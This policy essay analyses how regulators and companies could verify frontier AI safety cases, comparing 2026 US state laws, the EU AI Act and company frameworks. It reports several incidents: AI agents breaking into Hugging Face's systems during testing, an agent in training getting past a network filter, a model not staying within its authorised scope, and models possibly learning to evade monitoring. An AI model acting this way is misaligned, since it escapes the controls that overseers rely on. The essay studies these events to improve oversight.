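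Feakins, Habli and Morgan want developers to maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system, recording each hazard and what they did about it. They see this as the cure for "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. It could also help a verifier by providing records that are harder to slant than a document written after the test results are known, because the developer doesn't yet know what it will need to prove when it makes them.

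But giving the verifier more to read, as the proposal does, can't make up for missing science. Aircraft designers know fairly well how a change to an engine will affect safety, but AI developers often don't know how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Even a complete record of their decisions may therefore not be enough for the verifier to judge whether the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* itself predicts that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries will work poorly for frontier AI.

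### Ways to help the verifier

#### In-house expertise

Hiring experts is the most direct way to raise r. Under refusal by default, each extra point of r is worth $21m per submission. If developers submit ten systems a year, a team of 200 specialists costing $500,000 each per year would pay for itself if it raised r by half a point. By this standard, a verifier is unlikely to be overstaffed. It is more likely to struggle to find qualified people, since developers want to hire them too.

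Because people overestimate their understanding, the verifier should also measure r. It could plant submissions for deliberately unsafe systems among the real ones and count how many its reviewers approve. The results would show whether some kinds of argument fool reviewers more often, and the verifier could then demand stronger evidence for those. This is more reliable than hoping that reviewers will learn from experience, which they did not do in the laboratory experiment.

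#### Paid critics

The verifier could pay outside experts to attack each safety case. They are especially useful to a verifier with limited expertise, because one counterexample can disprove a complicated argument. Even a verifier that doesn't understand why a safeguard is supposed to work can see someone get past it.

Critics can also mislead. At the stakes in the running case, a critic is worth having, before fees, if it stops more than one unsafe system for every four safe ones it blocks. If the verifier paid for each objection, critics would submit many trivial ones, so it should pay a basic fee plus a bonus for flaws that it confirms and that change its decision. If a critic finds nothing, the verifier should ask how much time and access the critic had before treating this as evidence of safety.

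Clymer and colleagues' proposal for a separate "risk case" is one version of this idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities in other industries, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason to doubt the value of a second long document, but they count less against paying someone to break the system, because that produces evidence that is easier to check.

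#### Limits on form

A verifier could limit the length of a safety case or require a standard layout. Companies' disclosures tend to get longer over time. Jin and colleagues report that the average annual report filed with the US financial regulator grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and that General Electric's report for 2014 was 257 pages long.

A limit stops developers from adding needless complexity but can't remove the complexity a system already has. A limit that is too tight will bar the same safe systems that refusal by default would, or encourage developers to leave out the awkward parts. Short documents can also be unclear. In a speech looking back on the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled advising against the widespread use of PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch rather than think.

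Feakins, Habli and Morgan also warn against turning safety cases into fixed standards, because each one should fit its particular system and use. A reasonable compromise is to limit the length of the main argument but not the evidence behind it. The developer would have to state its claims and reasoning in, say, 50 pages, citing the evidence for each claim. The verifier would treat any claim it couldn't follow as unsupported. This gives the developer a reason to be clear without forcing it to discard evidence.

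#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. These evaluators could watch a system throughout development, which would make it easier to check the kind of record that Feakins, Habli and Morgan want. METR argues that such access will be necessary because the usual tests before release cannot show whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has only become better at evading the developer's monitoring.

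The disadvantage is that the evaluator depends on its host. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood that the review was to check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

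An embedded evaluator would have even more to lose from a dispute with the developer, since the developer could end its access. The verifier should therefore choose and pay the evaluator, as the central pool did in the Gujarat trial. The law should guarantee the evaluator's access and require it to report directly to the verifier.

Without a direct report, the verifier again has to interpret silence. Suppose embedded evaluators correctly identify every unsafe system, but developers block nine in ten unfavourable reports, and genuine trade secrets prevent reports on one in five safe systems. Only 34% of the systems without a report are then safe. The verifier should refuse them all, including the safe ones, which it would have approved if their evaluators had been free to report.

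## Applying the questions to laws and company commitments in 2026

As of early October 2026, no US law requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risk, and Illinois will also require an audit. Under the EU's code for general-purpose models, a developer should proceed only after concluding that the risks are acceptable, but the developer itself draws that conclusion. Company policies work similarly, except that the company can rewrite them.

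| Rule | Status | Who produces evidence | Threshold | If the evidence is inadequate | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer | Developer sets its own | Release, with a possible fine | Nobody before release |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Developer | Developer sets its own | Release, with a possible fine | Nobody before release |
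| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Developer and its auditor | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Release, with a possible fine | Private auditor, once a year |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, criteria due by 2028 | Developers that volunteer | None in the law | Release | Private body approved by the state |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Risk the developer judges acceptable | No release, if the developer admits the problem | Developer, then the EU's AI Office |
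| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Company and outside auditor | None reported | Release | Auditor and board committee |

### Publishing a plan and following it

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with over $500m in annual revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage, in one incident.

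The law does not require anyone to approve the model or the framework. An analysis for the California Legislature calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The state can fine a large developer up to $1m per violation, including for breaking its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run the $1m test from the earlier example and not to release a system that fails it. Running the test costs the developer $151m, mostly in expected lost earnings. Skipping it costs at most $1m in fines, even if the developer is certain to be caught. If New York and Illinois also fined it for the same lapse, the total for a first violation would still be at most $3m. Bad publicity would probably deter the developer more than these fines.

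The law also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that does one month of outside testing breaks the law if it promised two months, but not if it promised one. Economic theory therefore predicts that developers will write vague frameworks with few numbers.

OpenAI's documents are consistent with that prediction but don't prove it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements". OpenAI keeps practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework, so breaking a promise made only there may not violate SB 53. But OpenAI also had a reasonable motive for writing a second document, because the laws use definitions and compute thresholds that the older one does not.

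SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage lies about results, but it does much less to discourage slanted tests, because a developer can report a weak test accurately. Developers must also publish what they find but can largely decide what to look for, so some will look for less, as Polinsky and Shavell warned about disclosure rules.

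SB 53 puts the burden of proof on developers only in employment disputes. If an employee responsible for safety shows that they were probably punished in part for reporting a danger, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This rule may do more than the fines to encourage honest evidence, because staff know which tests the company skipped.

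New York's law is similar. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original bill required outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment removed this requirement. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that pressure from the technology industry contributed to the weaker final text.

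New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer with an unsafe system can provide these as easily as any other developer, so the filing is an uninformative test. The default is "no release" until the developer files, but the law does not require proof of safety.

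A new state office, funded by the large developers, will run the New York scheme and may consider further reporting requirements. It could therefore collect better evidence and hire people to read it. The office would probably need a new law before it could refuse a model because the evidence was poor.

All three states also define reportable incidents narrowly. An attack that injures nobody and does less than $1bn of damage generally counts only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI, calls for a duty to notify the victims when a model breaks into another organisation's protected systems during development or testing.

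### Paying someone to check the plan

Illinois adopted the first compulsory audits in July. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors will check whether a large developer has met the law's framework requirements and will examine its internal controls. They do not decide whether a model is safe, so a developer that follows a weak framework can pass. A bad report does not stop a release.

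Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. These rules remove the most direct incentive to lie, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Illinois has no central pool to pay auditors, as the Gujarat trial did, so an auditor that displeases its client still risks losing years of fees.

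Annual audits may also come too late. If a model earns most of its money within a year, a developer could release and replace it before an auditor reports on it. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and make them read documents on site, which would make complicated evidence harder to understand.

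Audits should still expose more broken promises. If the chance of detection rose from 10% to 90%, the expected fine for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $900,000, which is still small compared with the cost of a $10m test. Publication is likely to matter more than the fine. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so customers, insurers and people suing the company can use it.

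California's SB 813, signed on 9 September, does not require an audit. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". By 2028 the state must set criteria for approving independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI risks. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed SB 813 together with a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

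The final text of the bill lets these organisations charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that meets the standards is relevant but not conclusive. So a developer would volunteer for an audit mainly because it expects a good result that it might want to show to a court or a customer.

SB 813 requires each verification organisation to report its methods every year, but not how many systems it assessed or how many did badly. A developer could hire three organisations and show people only the best report. Requiring a count of assessments that outsiders can check would be a simple fix, and the state could add this requirement when it writes the criteria.

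The White House accord is weaker still. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump calls it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An unsafe developer could sign as readily as a safe one, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about a company's safety from its signature until they learn what the auditors may see and publish.

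### The European version

The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce that risk.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to define how much risk is acceptable and to go ahead only if they judge a model's risks to be within that limit. They also send a report, normally due before the model goes on sale, to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission.

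This rule has the form of a proof-of-safety requirement, but the developer writes the standard and decides whether its model meets it. The AI Office can ask for more information, test the model, and seek to have it restricted or withdrawn. If the office does nothing, the release is accepted by default, so the rule's value depends heavily on whether the office can understand the reports it receives.

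The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2bn for a company with sales of $40bn. For a company that size, skipping the $151m test would be unprofitable if the chance of a full fine exceeded about 13%. Under SB 53, skipping it would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught.

The EU will require developers to show that their systems meet its rules before selling them for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reports. For most high-risk uses, developers will do the assessment themselves. The requirement covers particular uses of AI, not the general abilities that frontier safety proposals address.

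### Companies that approve their own systems

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. On paper, this goes further than the US laws. The current policies answer the same questions as follows:

| Company | Evidence | Threshold | If the evidence is inadequate | Who decides |
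|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own tests, plus outside experts where appropriate | Remaining risk is "within acceptable levels" | No deployment | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case, once a model reaches a critical level of ability | Risk is acceptably low | No external launch | Internal review councils |
| Anthropic | Its own risk reports | Its own judgement | It may continue if it has no significant lead over rivals | Anthropic |

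OpenAI's framework contains a version of affirmative safety. If tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, OpenAI may treat the model as though it has. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is the right way to read a figure like Astra's 17.5%.

OpenAI followed this approach in August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking ability. It still began rolling out Astra on 3 September, with restrictions on the model's hacking abilities. The burden of proof determined how OpenAI classified the model, but OpenAI remained free to decide which safeguards were good enough.

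OpenAI also said in September that safety cases should come before frontier reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Developers would then have to prove safety before there is a finished system to test, using evidence from earlier models, the design of the training run and the strength of the containment around it.

Google DeepMind's policy is the closest to the safety-case proposals described at the start. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical level of ability needs a safety-case review before external launch, and large internal deployments can need one too. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes Google's rule that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, all of them part of Google, review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

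The same comparison quotes a promise, apparently from Anthropic's 2025 policy, to develop an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced to acceptable levels the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

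An economic argument supports Anthropic's change. A developer that pauses alone gives up $2bn. If a rival then sells an equally risky system to the same customers, society still loses an expected $1.5bn, and the pause only changes who makes the money. But every developer can use this argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A law that bound all of them would avoid the loss, but separate promises probably won't.

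#### When the prover is also the verifier

A developer that judges its own evidence has no one else to mislead. If it acted as one person who cared only about profit, it would approve a system whenever its earnings exceeded the loss it expected from an unsafe release, weighted by the probability that the system was unsafe. If it stood to earn $2bn from the release and lose L billion if the system turned out to be unsafe, it would require a probability of safety of at least 1 − 2/L. It would apply the 80% threshold that is right for society only if it expected an unsafe system to lose it $10bn. If it expected to lose $4bn, its threshold would be 50%, and at $2bn or less it would release anything.

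Within a company, the product team needs approval from a safety board that depends on the same revenue. This arrangement strengthens several earlier predictions. The board will find it hard to keep to a strict threshold once a product is nearly ready, and no outsider can force it to. It also has more room to choose a convenient interpretation of ambiguous evidence, because no outsider fixed the interpretation in advance. And if a bad result would trigger costly safeguards under the company's own policy, the product team has a reason not to run the test.

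A developer gains nothing by fooling itself about a danger that could ruin it, so its private tests may be better than the ones it would show to a regulator. But it has a reason to inflate the results it publishes.

### What the pauses and the shelved release show

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause covering its most capable models whenever they used tools. Reuters later cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

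These decisions are evidence against the crudest version of the models, in which a developer releases anything that will sell. OpenAI ran tests that could have produced bad results, and it acted on at least one bad result. This is somewhat reassuring for a drafter, because it means developers have informative tests for at least some dangers.

However, shelving the release may have cost OpenAI little, because GPT-6 Astra was still earning money and the company gave up only what the newer version would have added. If that was $300m, a developer interested only in profit would apply an 80% threshold once it expected an unsafe release to cost it $1.5bn. Shelving an upgrade is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a model it depended on to survive.

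The dates also show how self-approval can fail. OpenAI was confident enough in its safeguards to resume its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent escaped its restrictions. This is a single case, and the escape may have involved a different run, but an outside verifier with the power to refuse permission might have asked for more evidence in August.

The attack and the escape happened before any release, so a rule covering only releases would not have prevented either. These incidents are the best evidence from 2026 for requiring proof before training or internal use.

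None of this shows how a legal requirement would work. Outsiders see the pauses a company announces, but not when it had doubts and carried on. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. A senator had opened an inquiry into the attack, several states were passing laws, and a company that hopes to influence those laws benefits from showing restraint. Once a law passed, that pressure might fade, or the law might sustain it.

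A legal requirement would also change the tests. OpenAI designed a test for its own use that checks whether models stay within their authorised scope, and no regulator treated the result as decisive. If regulators required developers to pass it, developers would have a reason to replace it with one just convincing enough to win approval. And because OpenAI could resume whenever it chose, the pauses don't show how long a regulator would take to approve a system or how many safe systems it would refuse.

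The promises to admit embedded evaluators are even weaker evidence, because they concern the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to them in an essay of 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. OpenAI's quick response suggests that developers find such steps easier when rivals take them too. But the value of the promises depends on who selects the evaluators and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

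*California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing services from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A government could fund ten such investigations for $4m, a tenth of what the regulator in the running case spends on testing one system, so cost is a weak reason to leave the verifier dependent on the company it investigates.

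### What each side wants from a mandatory rule

OpenAI now wants mandatory national rules. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asks Congress to require common testing and independent assessment, but only for the few well-resourced companies that build the most capable models. He concedes that those companies "largely set their own rules" today. OpenAI has supported the New York and Illinois laws and both California laws.

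Part of Lehane's proposal resembles a proof-of-safety requirement, because developers would have to monitor for misaligned behaviour and show that they had effective safeguards. He also wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. But he doesn't say who would have to prove that a system met those standards, or what would happen if the evidence were unclear. OpenAI would benefit if rivals had to pause whenever it did, which is a reason to examine the details. Still, the earlier example of a developer pausing alone suggests that a common rule would benefit the public too.

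#### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Others prefer private certifiers, with protection from lawsuits for developers whose systems pass. SB 813, sponsored by the organisation Fathom (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026), began this way. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version in which private bodies would certify AI systems and certification could shield developers in civil cases. In a later draft, described by the California Assembly, a state commission would set both minimum and advanced standards. The law that passed includes neither the shield nor the two levels of standards.

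The argument for certifiers is that specialists can update their tests faster than a legislature can, and that developers will volunteer for certification if the reward is large enough. The reward depends on how much liability the certificate removes. A developer that expected to pay for all $14bn of harm to others would not release an untested system, because it would lose $2.2bn on average (2 − 0.3 × 14). A certificate that removed the liability would let it earn $2bn. The developer would therefore release the system only with a certificate, so the certifier's standard would become the approval threshold.

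Competition among certifiers could then do damage. Suppose two certifiers pass every safe system, but one passes 20% of unsafe systems and the other passes 58%. A developer that doesn't know whether its system is safe earns about $230m more on average with the laxer certifier, while society's gain falls from $1.38bn to nothing. To prevent this, the state would have to assign certifiers, or test them with deliberately unsafe systems and expel the lax ones. SB 813 at least directs the state to write procedures for suspending and removing verifiers.

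The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would require much less of developers in exchange for protection from liability. They would not be liable for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so developers would have a reason not to look for risks. In the running case, the optional test is worthwhile for the developer only if an unsafe release would cost it more than $2.01bn, and the bill could reduce the cost of an unsafe release to nearly zero.

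#### Proof before development

Miotti and others who want proof of safety before development can point out that every rule in force lets developers start training without it. The events of July and September support their view about timing. The main objection is still that nobody knows how to prove an untrained model will be safe, so a high threshold would act as a ban.

A narrower requirement could start with containment, for which better evidence is available. Before a training run, a developer could pay outside experts to try to break out of the training environment, using the developer's most capable existing model. The verifier could choose the experts, count their attempts and refuse permission for the run if any succeeded. The verifier could see whether someone had escaped without understanding the new model's goals. Passing the test would not prove that the new model was safe, since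 it might find a way out that the experts missed.
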